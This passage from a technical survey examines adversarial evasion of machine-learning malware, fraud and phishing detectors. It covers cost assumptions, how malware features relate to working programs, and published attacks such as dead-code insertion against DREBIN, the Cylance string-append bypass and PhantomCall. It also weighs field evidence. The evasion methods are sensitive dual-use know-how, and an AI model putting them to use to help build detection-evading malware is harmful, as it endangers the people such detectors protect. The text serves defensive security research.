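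The argument is sound, but a safe lower bound on the cost of a disguise is hard to find. Suppose the bank assumes that the disguise costs at least $250, and someone then starts selling software that does it for $40. A $200 payment now earns the fraudster $160. Even a small drop in cost can matter. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) explains that people manipulate their data when the cost is slightly below the benefit and stop when it is slightly above, so a drop from $201 to $199 exposes every $200 payment. Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing the device type at only 10 cents because software can already do it.

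The bound can also be wrong even if prices stay the same. Kireev and colleagues count the cost of each altered row separately, but a fraudster can buy the $300 disguise once and use it for 20 payments of $200. The disguise then costs $15 per payment, and the total profit is $3,700.

Costs also differ between attackers. A fraudster who already owns a suitable phone pays nothing for the disguise, so the bound has to fit the best-equipped attacker. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) study learning when people differ in their ability to manipulate their data and the learner does not know each person's ability. They prove that in some cases the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers, even if the learner sees both the original and the manipulated data.

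Underestimating an attacker's budget can be expensive. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model to resist an attacker with $10 and then attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a high profit. They call the need for correct estimates the main limitation of their work.

A very low bound is safer, but it makes the model less useful. If the defender assumes that every change is free, the model can rely only on columns that the attacker cannot change. On HomeCredit, this resulted in an accuracy of 55.6 percent.

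*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out that honest people can suffer too. Someone whom the classifier wrongly rejects may also pay to change their data, which corrects the mistake. For the school that counts books, the right threshold was 139 at a true cost of 0.05 per book. If the school cautiously assumes a cost of 0.04, it expects families to buy up to 49 books instead of 39 and sets the threshold at 149. Families that started with 100 to 109 books deserve admission but won't buy enough books to reach 149.

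Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, for any error in the relative costs of changing different columns, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs may do no better than chance. They constructed that population as a worst case, but even when each of two classes follows a simple bell curve, a small error about the cheapest kind of change can add about 25 percentage points to the error rate.

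Their remedy is to train against a set of plausible costs and minimise the error under the worst of them. The resulting guarantee holds as long as the true cost stays within the set. In the disguise example, a range of $250 to $400 would have failed when the software appeared, while a range of $10 to $400 would have covered it. A wider range gives a weaker guarantee, so they advise keeping the range no wider than necessary.

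*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) uses a similar worst-case objective for unknown costs. It also covers a defender who can change the costs but incurs a penalty for doing so. For example, a bank could require customers to register each new device in person, which would make the $40 software useless by itself. If the disguise then costs more than $2,000, the fraudster loses money on both payments. The drawback is that honest customers would also have to visit a branch whenever they buy a phone.

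## Why changing malware features means building a working program

A card fraudster can sometimes change a single column, such as the device type. Malware authors can't change columns one at a time, because they have to change the program, and extraction software then recomputes the whole row.

This difference doesn't show in the rows. *The Android Malware Handbook* (Han, Mandujano and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to turn a programming detail into a column. The column can hold a 1 if an app calls a certain function of the operating system and a 0 if it doesn't, or it can hold a statistic, such as the number of calls. Such columns look like "has a mortgage" and "number of late payments" in a lender's table.

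Malware authors seem to have more control over their features than loan applicants do. They write the entire file, so no column is beyond their control in the way that a verified income is beyond an applicant's. But they can change the values only by changing the file, and most values depend on parts of the file that the program needs.

Malware researchers often have a file's numerical features but not the file itself. *EMBER2024* published feature vectors, labels and identifying codes for more than 3.2 million files, but could not publish the files. It supplies software that researchers with the right kind of account can use to download them from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A researcher who doesn't download the files can change any of the 2,568 numbers in a feature vector, but has no program to modify.

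### What the columns record

Malware detectors use several kinds of data, and a change to a value means something different in each.

| What the row records | Example of a column | How to raise the value | How to lower the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and calls | The app asks to send text messages | Add the request | Do without the function or achieve it another way |
| File statistics | Number of readable strings | Add text to the file | Remove text that the program does not need |
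| Hashed names | Imported functions assigned to column 17 | Import another function from that group | Remove or replace one |
| Raw bytes | Value of the 5,000th byte | Overwrite it, if the program can do without the old value | The same |
| Call graph | Function A calls function B | Insert the call | Remove or reroute the call |
| Behaviour while running | Number of files opened | Open more files during the test | Open fewer files during the test |

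DREBIN, an Android malware detector (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, *Drebin*, 2017; first presented in 2014), uses the first kind. It extracts eight sets of strings from each app without running it. Four come from the manifest: the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it responds to. The other four come from the code: restricted calls, the permissions those calls use, suspicious calls, and network addresses. Every string in the dataset became a column, about 545,000 in all, with a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it doesn't.

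A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns one weight per column, choosing weights that place the boundary between harmless and malicious apps as far as possible from the nearest examples. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains. In tests on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, DREBIN detected 94 percent of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless apps.

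The malware family FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers that its authors own. Four features related to text messages add an average of 3.05 to its malware score: a suspicious call (1.12), the permission to send messages (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57) and a restricted call (0.52). An attack on the row can set all four to zero, but if the authors removed the same four things from the app, it could no longer send the messages that earn them money.

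The columns also depend on each other. A request for permission to send messages automatically adds the telephony entry to the manifest. Deleting only the permission leaves a row that describes an app making a restricted call without permission. Arp and colleagues say this may be a sign that the app has broken into the phone's operating system, so the edit could make the app look more suspicious to an analyst.

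Malware writers can turn some ones into zeros without losing any functionality. In the GoldDream family, the address of the server that the malware contacts adds 0.93 to the score, but its writers could move to another server. Variants of DroidKungFu share the names of certain background services, which their writers could change wherever the names occur. If the new address or name was not in the training data, DREBIN has no column for it, so the change doesn't turn any zero into a one.

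### File statistics and hashed names

The latest version of the EMBER format includes byte counts, measures of randomness, header fields, code-signing details and counts for 76 strings or patterns of text.

Even neighbouring header fields can differ in how freely an attacker can change them, but a gradient attack treats them all simply as numbers. EMBER2024 records every entry in the DOS header, a block that Windows files still carry for historical reasons. Windows ignores most of these entries, but one gives the location of the modern header, and the program will not load if it is wrong. Other columns hold the sizes and locations of memory regions that Windows needs to start the program.

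The format also covers Android apps, PDF files and Linux programs, but for these only the first 696 numbers can be nonzero. So no PDF could produce a row with a 5 in column 1,000.

Hashed columns are the hardest to interpret. There are too many possible imported function names to give each its own column, so a formula called a hash function assigns every name to one of a fixed number of columns. EMBER2024 also hashes the entries of the Rich header, which records details of how developers compiled and linked the program.

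If 10,000 function names share 1,000 columns, each column covers about ten names. A 2 in column 17 means the program imports two of that column's functions, but the row doesn't show which two. An attacker who wants to change the 2 to a 3 can find the candidates by running the formula that assigns names to columns on all the known names. The attacker still has to add a valid import to the program, which also raises the total number of imports and may require another library.

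In some versions of the formula, about half of the names subtract 1 instead of adding it, so that names sharing a column tend to cancel out. Adding an import can then lower a value, and a zero may mean that a column has no imports or that it has two that cancel.

Some working programs have feature rows that evade detectors. The EMBER2024 dataset includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. In the ordinary test, the dataset's standard detector, a set of boosted trees, ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, with a precision-recall score of 0.997 out of 1. The score fell to 0.572 when the challenge files were used as the malware in the test.

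Part of that fall comes from the mix of files. The ordinary test has as many malicious files as harmless ones, while the challenge test has about 48 harmless files for each malicious one. But the mix can't explain all of the fall, because the score was still 0.899 in a test with malware families absent from the training data, where malicious files were even rarer. The challenge files are therefore unusually hard to detect, although the people who wrote them may not have tried to fool machine learning.

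### Bytes, graphs and behaviour

When a detector receives a file's raw bytes, anyone can save an altered row as a file, but hardly any such file is a working program. A changed byte in the code may turn one instruction into another, or make the processor read the following bytes differently. Kolosnjaji and colleagues avoided this by adding bytes only at the end of the file.

A program's call graph has a node for each function and an arrow wherever one function calls another. *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs* (2024) describes a detector that extracts this graph from an Android app, scans it for critical operating-system calls and passes the result to a neural network. An attack on the graph can delete the arrow from ransomware's file-finding function to its encryption function. In the real program, the encryption function still has to receive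 those files, so the attacker would have to reroute the call or merge the functions, and either change alters other parts of the graph.

All of these features come from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox and records what it does. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) study a dynamic-analysis detector used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. They report that machine learning on these behaviour records is vulnerable to evasion and to spurious correlations, in which a detector relies on details unrelated to malicious behaviour.

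Padding a program with unused code does not change what it does in a sandbox. An attacker can raise some feature values by making the program do extra things, but can lower the values for malicious actions only by making it perform fewer of them during the test. Malware can check whether it is in a virtual machine or under observation and, if so, hide its purpose, according to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025). The sandbox record then looks harmless, even though the program still attacks its victims.

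### Which values can only go up

An attacker who has only the finished program can usually add to it but has trouble removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of imported functions, which an attacker can't remove without the source code. Criminals who buy finished malware may not have the source code, in which case they can increase the number of imported functions but not reduce it.

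Shares and averages can fall even if the attacker only adds things. Suppose a program imports 200 functions, of which 20 are typical of malware. If the attacker adds 200 harmless imports, the 20 suspicious ones remain, but their share falls from 10 to 5 percent. Gimenez and colleagues call byte histograms fragile for the same reason.

The 40 selected features are hard to lower without the source code. They include the number of sections in the file, the number of imported functions and the total entropy, or randomness, of a section. Total entropy is safer to use than average entropy because adding content cannot reduce the total.

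Their formal argument compares programs by what the attacker can make of them. Write P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′. A feature map φ is monotonic if no such change lowers any feature:

P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every column.

Suppose the detector's score f never falls when a feature rises, and the detector flags programs that score at least τ. For a flagged program P,

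f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ,

so the detector also flags every P′ that the attacker can make. The detector of Incer and colleagues relies on the same principle, and this argument spells out what it requires of the features. The size of the change does not matter, so the attacker can add as much as they like.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can replace one function with another that does the same job. Suppose a program calls function A five times to open files and never calls the equivalent function B. Replacing two of the calls to A with calls to B changes the counts from (5, 0) to (3, 2), so the column for A falls. A column that counts A and B together stays at 5. Gimenez and colleagues propose a neural network that learns such combinations from examples of altered programs, but they point out that it offers no certified protection because it can learn only from the changes in its training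 data.

The guarantee also fails against an attacker with the source code, who can lower almost any count by rewriting the program.

### What must still work after the change

A rewritten program is useful to the attacker only if it still does its job. No general procedure can confirm that two programs behave alike. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish.

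Suppose program A displays a word and stops. Program B first runs another program, Q, with its output hidden, then does the same as A. B displays the word if and only if Q finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any two programs behave the same could therefore determine whether any program Q finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Proofs are still possible for particular programs. Adding data that a program never reads does not change its behaviour, but the attacker has to be sure that nothing reads the data. Some programs check their own files for changes and refuse to run if they find any.

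In most cases the attacker has to rely on tests, which can miss faults. Arp and colleagues note that Android malware often stays inactive until it receives the message that the phone has restarted. If a tester opens an altered app but never restarts the phone, the app can pass the test even though its malicious part no longer works.

The other problem-space constraints also apply to programs. The available transformations depend on the attacker's tools and access to source code. The modified program must also be plausible, and a torch app with permission to read messages would not be. Modifying a program can also leave artifacts. EMBER2024 has 88 columns for parsing errors and warnings, because malicious files often fail to parse correctly, especially if someone has modified them after compilation.

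Each kind of change puts different parts of the program at risk.

| Kind of change | What the attacker must preserve | What may reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unused data | The file's ability to load and pass its own checks | Data with no purpose |
| Adding code that never runs | The original code and its links to other parts | Code that nothing can reach |
| Adding code that runs | The program's results, timing and use of memory | Calls that achieve nothing |
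| Replacing code with an equivalent | The same results for all inputs that matter | Unusual ways of doing ordinary things |
| Removing or renaming parts | Everything that refers to those parts | Gaps or odd names |
| Compressing or encrypting the program | Its ability to restore itself exactly | High randomness and the code that restores it |

The last kind can hide many static features at once, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious simply because someone has packed or disguised it. Their own attack instead adds code that never runs.

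### An attack with code from harmless apps

Their experiment shows most clearly that an attack on malware features can produce a real program. They collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as harmless if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they discarded the rest. They trained the detectors on two thirds of the apps and tested them on the remaining third, which included 5,952 malicious apps.

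They attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that Demontis and colleagues designed. Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight so that the weights are spread more evenly across features. Suppose an ordinary SVM gives an app a score of 2.0 and the attacker can add features with weights of −1.0, −0.8 and −0.4. Adding all three brings the score to −0.2. If no weight can exceed 0.2 in size, the attacker needs at least eleven additions to bring the same score below zero.

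Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely, including its weights. They identified the features that most strongly suggest a harmless app, then found harmless apps that contain them. From those apps they extracted the code behind each feature and any other code it depends on. They kept only the pieces of code that lowered the detector's malware score even after counting the other features that the code would add.

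For each malicious app, the attack selects pieces of code, starting with those that should lower the app's score most, until the predicted score is low enough. It then inserts all of them and checks the finished app. Early trials had added suspiciously many permissions, so the researchers allowed each piece to add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

The added code sits behind a condition that is never true when the app runs, so the malicious code runs as before. A program that removes dead code cannot easily recognise the additions, because it is hard to establish by static analysis that the condition is never true. The added code also looks more natural than isolated calls would, because it comes from real apps.

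Even so, an addition can change how an app behaves. If an Android app declares in its manifest that it opens PDF files, the phone will offer the app whenever the user taps a PDF. This would happen even if the code behind the declaration were unreachable, so Pierazzi and colleagues did not transfer such declarations.

The attack had two versions. The low-confidence version only required the altered app to score below the threshold, while the high-confidence version required it to score about as low as typical harmless apps.

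| Detector | Aim | Malicious apps detected before the attack | Altered apps built without errors | Built apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | High confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds. Because Sec-SVM limits each weight, evading it required adding more features than evading DREBIN. The altered apps still had similar general statistics in both cases, and most stayed within the range that covers 99.7 percent of harmless apps.

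Cortellazzi and colleagues later tested the approach on about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again found it practical to evade both detectors.

### What the 100 percent leaves out

The success rate covers only apps that the researchers managed to build. If every failed build counts as a failed attack, the rate against Sec-SVM with high confidence is 73.3 percent, or about 3,010 of 4,108 apps. In the easiest case, DREBIN with low confidence, the rate is 89.5 percent, or about 4,770 of 5,330.

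Pierazzi and colleagues blame the failures on bugs in the research software that modified the apps. For example, it could not write some large apps made for older versions of Android. This is reasonable, and a determined attacker might fix the bugs or try other pieces of code. But the failure rate rose from 10.5 to 26.7 percent as the attack became more demanding, so the failed builds are probably not a random sample. Nobody knows how many of these apps would have worked and evaded detection with better software.

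The attack rates for Sec-SVM and DREBIN describe different groups of malware, so comparing them needs care. Each rate excludes the apps that the detector missed before anyone altered them, which were 31 percent of the malicious test apps for Sec-SVM and 10 percent for DREBIN. Demontis and colleagues had accepted some loss of detection in Sec-SVM in exchange for robustness, but Pierazzi and colleagues say that minor problems in training their own version also contributed to the loss.

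The researchers checked that the altered apps worked by installing and starting them on an emulator, a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test. It catches badly broken apps but does not explore everything an app can do. They expect the malicious part to survive mainly because the attack deletes nothing and adds only code that never runs. This is a good argument, but they did not observe the malicious behaviour of each altered app, so malware that waits for a restart could have stopped working without their noticing.

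They divided the apps at random instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones. This favoured the detectors, because they had trained on malware from the same period as the test apps. With a split by date, some of the evasions might have come from ordinary changes in malware over time and not from the attack.

Both detectors use only static analysis. If a dynamic detector had run the altered apps, it would have recorded the same behaviour as in the originals, because none of the added code runs. To change the recorded behaviour, the attacker would have to add code that does run, which is more likely to interfere with the malicious part.

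## What evasive programs cost to build, and what attackers do in practice

Pierazzi and colleagues needed less than 100 seconds of computing time to alter most of their Android apps, but first they had to write the software that moves code from one app to another. An attacker who wants to get programs past a detector has five kinds of cost:

- designing the changes and writing software that makes them;
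- preparing each program;
- querying the detector, or a substitute for it;
- checking that each altered program still works;
- repairing the attack when the detector changes.

The attacker designs the attack once, but has to repeat the preparation, queries and checks for every program. When the vendor updates the detector, the attacker may have to redo part of the design.

Suppose the design costs D, the attacker alters n programs before the detector changes, and the costs for each program add up to v. If a share s of the altered programs both evade the detector and still work, each usable program costs

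(D/n + v) / s.

Suppose an attack costs $4,000 to design (D) and $2 to apply to each program (v), and 80% of the altered programs are usable (s = 0.8). Each usable program then costs $502.50 if the attacker alters 10 programs, but $7.50 if the attacker alters 1,000. If the vendor repairs the detector after the first 100, each usable program costs $52.50. An attack spreads most easily when design accounts for nearly all of its cost and other people can copy the design for free.

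### One list of strings for hundreds of programs

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber published an attack of this kind on Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product from BlackBerry that relied heavily on a neural network. They found that the model's score depended heavily on strings in the file, and that the model was strongly biased towards accepting one particular game. They could change a malicious file's score enough to evade detection by appending a selected list of strings to the file.

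Ashkenazy said the analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The attack worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. If the week was 40 hours of work, that averages 4 hours per program over the top ten, or about 6 minutes per program over the 384.

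Other estimates of the success rate are lower. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives a reported rate of about 85 percent and a rate of 50 percent from Cylance's own tests. It describes the effort required as low in either case, because even an unsophisticated attacker could append strings to any program they had. Neither the warning nor the SearchSecurity article reports how many altered files still worked.

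BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one component of the product, in certain circumstances. The company had a fix ready three days after the researchers published. The fix added checks for tampering to the software that extracts the features, changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

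The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, so the list may have been useful for only a few days. But the center thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection, and it warned that the researchers' method of finding such features would probably work on other products that use machine learning.

Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block known strings, but that attackers would easily get around this. Correcting the model's bias would take more work, because Cylance would have to choose new features, retrain the model and test it thoroughly.

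### Evading a detector that watches programs run

The Cylance model examined files without running them. If a detector instead runs the program in a sandbox, the attacker has to change how the program behaves there, and that behavior may vary between runs.

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks neural networks that detect malware from the sequence of operating-system calls a program makes while it runs. It keeps the program's own calls and inserts others between them where they should affect the detector most. In a test that modified only recorded call sequences, the median sample needed 12 added calls, compared with 110 for an earlier method by Rosenberg and colleagues.

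A real program may make a different sequence of calls each time it runs because of timing, the state of the network or random choices in its code. An extra call that disrupts one sequence may have no effect on another. Digregorio and colleagues therefore ran each program five times before attacking it. One of their two strategies attacks the longest recorded sequence, and the other looks for additions that work on all the recorded sequences. They then ran each altered program another five times. At up to 300 seconds per run, the ten runs for one strategy can take 50 minutes of sandbox time per program, although they had 35 virtual machines to share the work.

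The highest reported success rate on real programs, 99 percent, comes from 72 of 73 runs in the narrowest setting, which allowed few added calls and included only programs with a small choice of calls to add. At five runs per program, those 73 runs cover only about 15 programs. In the widest setting, 57 percent of runs evaded the detector with one strategy and 65 percent with the other.

In those tests the attacker had full access to the detector. When Digregorio and colleagues prepared programs against one detector and tried them on another, between 47 and 63 percent of runs succeeded. But they had adjusted the second detector so that it raised false alarms on 10 to 32.5 percent of harmless programs, because at its recommended false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent it did not recognise the original malware accurately enough for a meaningful test.

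To test whether the altered programs still worked, the researchers checked whether the actions common to all runs of the original also appeared in the runs of the altered version. They did in 89 percent of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound because some of the differences may be due to chance.

They report the 89 percent separately from the evasion rate, and multiplying the two rates would not give the share of programs that both evade detection and work. A program that crashes early does nothing suspicious, so a behavioural detector may well classify it as benign. Failures could therefore be more common among the programs that evade than among the rest.

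### Searching program by program

*PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack that changes a Windows program's call graph by adding functions that run but have no effect, along with calls to them. After each change, the attack software queries the detector for its score and uses it to select what to try next.

The researchers tested the attack on three research detectors. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes, MalGraph combines the call graph with the structure of each function, and SAFE+GNN combines the call graph with a summary of each function's code. With the best version of the attack, 85 to 100 percent of the programs that a detector had flagged evaded it, depending on the detector and its threshold.

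On a server with three graphics cards, a successful evasion took between 3 seconds and about 7 minutes. These times exclude the programs on which the attack failed and the work of adapting the attack to each detector. Adding one to three functions at a time was enough to evade MalConv and MalGraph, but against SAFE+GNN it worked for only 4 percent of programs. Against that detector, the attack had to add thousands of functions at a time, which in one setting made the typical file 16.5 percent larger.

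The researchers also rebuilt an earlier attack that changes only the numbers describing the graph. In one test against MalGraph, this feature-space attack produced 1,352 evasions an hour, while *PhantomCall* produced 36. However, the feature-space attack produced no runnable programs.

An attack with a lower success rate can produce evasive programs faster. In one test against MalConv, a careful search succeeded on 99 percent of programs and took 24 seconds per success. A version that made its changes at random succeeded on only 38 percent but took 3 seconds per success. Even if each failure also took 3 seconds, the random version would produce more than 400 evasive programs an hour, compared with 150 for the careful search. An attacker who has a large collection of malware and does not care which programs get through would choose the random version.

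The success rates include some broken programs. In a sandbox test, 147 of 1,706 evasive programs (8.6 percent) behaved differently from their originals, beyond the normal variation between runs. Many of these programs read extra data from a fixed position at the end of their own file, and the added code had moved that data.

In one setting, the attack evaded MalConv with every program, but only 86 percent of those the researchers checked kept their behaviour. The usable share is therefore probably about 86 percent, though this is uncertain because the check excluded programs that made fewer than 20 system calls in the sandbox.

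Changes to the detectors hindered the attack to different degrees. After the researchers retrained each detector on 300 altered programs along with harmless ones, the attack succeeded 81 percent of the time against MalConv, 83 percent against MalGraph and 26 percent against SAFE+GNN. Evasion also took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long against the first two. A simple rule based on traces of the added functions caught 99.9 percent of the altered programs and falsely flagged 0.1 percent of harmless ones, but it caught only 10.5 percent of the altered programs after the researchers made a small change to the attack.

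The table compares the three attacks.

| | Cylance bypass | Tarallo | PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | About a week, including the blog post | No figure | No figure |
| Access to the detector | A downloaded copy of the product | Full access, or a substitute | A score for every attempt |
| Work for each program | Append the same strings | Five sandbox runs, a search, then five more runs | 3 seconds to 7 minutes of searching |
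| Success rate | 50 to 90 percent of programs | 57 to 99 percent of runs with full access; 47 to 63 percent with a substitute | 85 to 100 percent of programs |
| Programs that still worked | No figure | 89 percent | 91 percent of those checked |
| After the detector changed | Vendor patched it in days | Not tested | 26 to 83 percent success |

Only the Cylance attack has an estimate of the human work involved, and it needed by far the fewest resources per program. The other two attacks need a new search for each program, but if someone published the search software, the next attacker would need only computing power, queries and checks.

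### From research detectors to commercial products

*PhantomCall* also scanned 5,029 of its evasive files with four antivirus products. Bitdefender missed 14 percent, Norton 17 percent and Microsoft Defender 18 percent. ClamAV, which only compares files with known patterns, missed 74 percent. An earlier attack called MalGuise got similar results on all four.

All of these files had already evaded a research detector, but the three commercial products that combine several methods caught more than 80 percent of them. The researchers suggest that the products detected features that the attack does not change, such as imported functions and strings. They do not report how many of the unaltered files each product missed, so the attack may not be responsible for all of the 14 to 18 percent that went undetected. The products scanned the files without running them, so the test did not cover protection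 based on behaviour.

A system with several parts can also give an attacker an easier target. Gmail first looks for obvious signs of malware in an attachment, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that Google has published, is one of the programs that identify the type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attacked Magika instead of the scanners. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify its type in 90 percent of cases, which could send the file to the wrong scanner.

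The researchers worked with Google and showed that some of their files could get past Gmail's whole system, though the 90 percent figure applies to Magika alone. They needed no substitute model because Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published. Google has since deployed a defence developed in the study. Against the defended model, an attacker with ample resources who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

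Nasr and colleagues accept that the number of changed bytes is not necessarily the best measure for malware, but they use it to indicate how difficult an attack is and to compare defences. They also consider it realistic that an attacker would first write the malware and then disguise it, because writing malware and fooling a neural network take different skills.

Deployed systems can also make query-based attacks harder. For image classifiers, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports weaker results against real cloud services than the published success rates of over 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

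### What the field evidence shows

Researchers created all of these attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that criminals use similar methods. The idea came from a research seminar where people from industry seemed unworried by the many published attacks on machine learning, and some said that "real attackers guess".

The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords and other data. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to judge. The vast majority of these pages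 were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that an attacker will use the cheapest method that works. Their example is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts measure only part of an attack's efficiency, because they leave out the time people spent on it.

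Researchers rarely measure that time. The team found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among the 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none included human effort. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan had already criticised research on attacks and defences in *SpacePhish* (2022) for giving little consideration to their cost.

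Real systems also have more layers of defense than the models in most experiments. At Facebook, the first layers of the spam detection system are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and does not respond immediately, so an attack like *PhantomCall* would not get the score it needs after every change.

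Nasr and colleagues agree that fooling a model with gradients is rarely the easiest way to achieve an attacker's goal, but they present Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is usually laborious, but Magika, which Gmail uses, was public, and a standard attack fooled it. Whether a gradient attack is the easiest option therefore depends on the target, and a vendor can make such an attack easier by publishing its model.

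### Phishing, fraud and network attacks

Phishing pages are easier to change than programs because they only have to display properly and deceive a visitor. Checking that a changed page still deceives visitors is the equivalent of checking that malware still works. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should ask whether a page that fools the detector also fools people. The attacker's effort is wasted if the changes make visitors too suspicious to enter their passwords.

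A page may also have to evade more than one model, as it must with the two classifiers in Google's phishing page detector (Miao et al., 2023). Google's system was showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022.

The prices that Kireev and colleagues assumed suggest that evasion can be profitable in payment fraud, but those prices don't show what fraudsters did.

Researchers argue even more strongly that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker cannot see the model's gradients, that outsiders are not meant to query these systems, and that the features depend on each other. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be more practical. However, its claim that gradient attacks are absent in practice relies on work by Apruzzese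 and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence from the field.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the detector keeps changing. In the cost formula, frequent updates reduce n, the number of uses over which the attacker can spread the cost of the design. Frequent updates help less against attackers who guess, because they spend little on the design.

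### Attacks that nobody would notice

Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients. Incident databases contain only events that someone noticed and reported, and a victim may never learn why a detector missed a file.

The phishing data has a similar gap, because it covers only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who follows the advice of Biggio and colleagues would keep changing the page until the model accepted it with high confidence. That page would not be among the 9,000, so the sample is biased towards clumsy attacks over successful ones.

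Even when analysts catch an evasive file, they may not be able to tell how its author made it, because strings chosen with gradients look much like strings copied from a harmless program. The Cylance attack is well documented because its inventors published it. Neither BlackBerry nor the CERT Coordination Center mentions any criminal use of it, but criminals would have had good reason to hide that they used it.

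The field evidence therefore makes it likely that simple methods are common, but it cannot show that gradient attacks are rare among undetected evasions. The argument from cost does not depend on which evasions are detected. If old tricks still work, most attackers have little reason to spend more on elaborate ones. That could change as defenders block the old tricks or as attack software becomes cheaper.

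Language models that write code could lower the cost of designing and repairing attacks, but attackers would still need to check that each rewritten program works. To show that evasion had become cheaper, a study would have to measure the share of rewritten programs that both work and evade a learned detector, and compare the total cost with and without the language model. The detector would have to be a learned one because most of the altered files in the *PhantomCall* test evaded ClamAV, which only looks for known patterns, without help from a language model.

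## What a robustness score on feature vectors proves

Building and checking evasive programs takes far longer than changing feature vectors, so many researchers test detectors only on altered vectors and report the share that evade detection. What we can conclude from this share about real programs depends on how two sets of feature vectors overlap.

For each program, let S be the set of vectors that a test may try, given its perturbation budget and feature-space constraints. Let R be the reachable set, the vectors that the attacker can produce by changing the real program.

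| Result of the test for one program | What follows for real attacks |
|---|---|
| An evading vector in S but outside R | Nothing, because nobody can build that program |
| An evading vector in both S and R | The attacker can evade the detector |
| A search of S that finds no evading vector | Nothing certain, because the search may have missed one and R may extend beyond S |
| A proof that no vector in S evades, when R extends beyond S | No real evasion inside S; the rest of R remains open |
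| A proof that no vector in S evades, when S contains all of R | The attacker cannot evade the detector |

The last row applies the necessary condition for a realisable attack. This requires a proof that no attack on the feature vector succeeds, which a failed search, like the early attacks on defensive distillation, does not provide.

All of S lies inside R for some tables, but rarely in malware tests. If a loan applicant may ask for any amount and the test changes only the amount, every evading row describes an application the applicant can submit. The reported share is then a minimum, since the applicant may also be able to change other columns.

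### A hundred detected programs

Suppose a detector flags 100 malicious programs, and for each one a tester searches S, the set of allowed feature vectors. The search finds evading vectors for 80 programs, but only 10 of these have an evading vector in S that a working program can produce. Another 15 programs have working variants that evade the detector with vectors outside S, for example because they change more features than the budget allows.

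| What the tester finds in S | Programs | Programs that can really evade |
|---|---|---|
| An evading vector that someone can build | 10 | 10 |
| Only evading vectors that nobody can build | 70 | 9 |
| No evading vector | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

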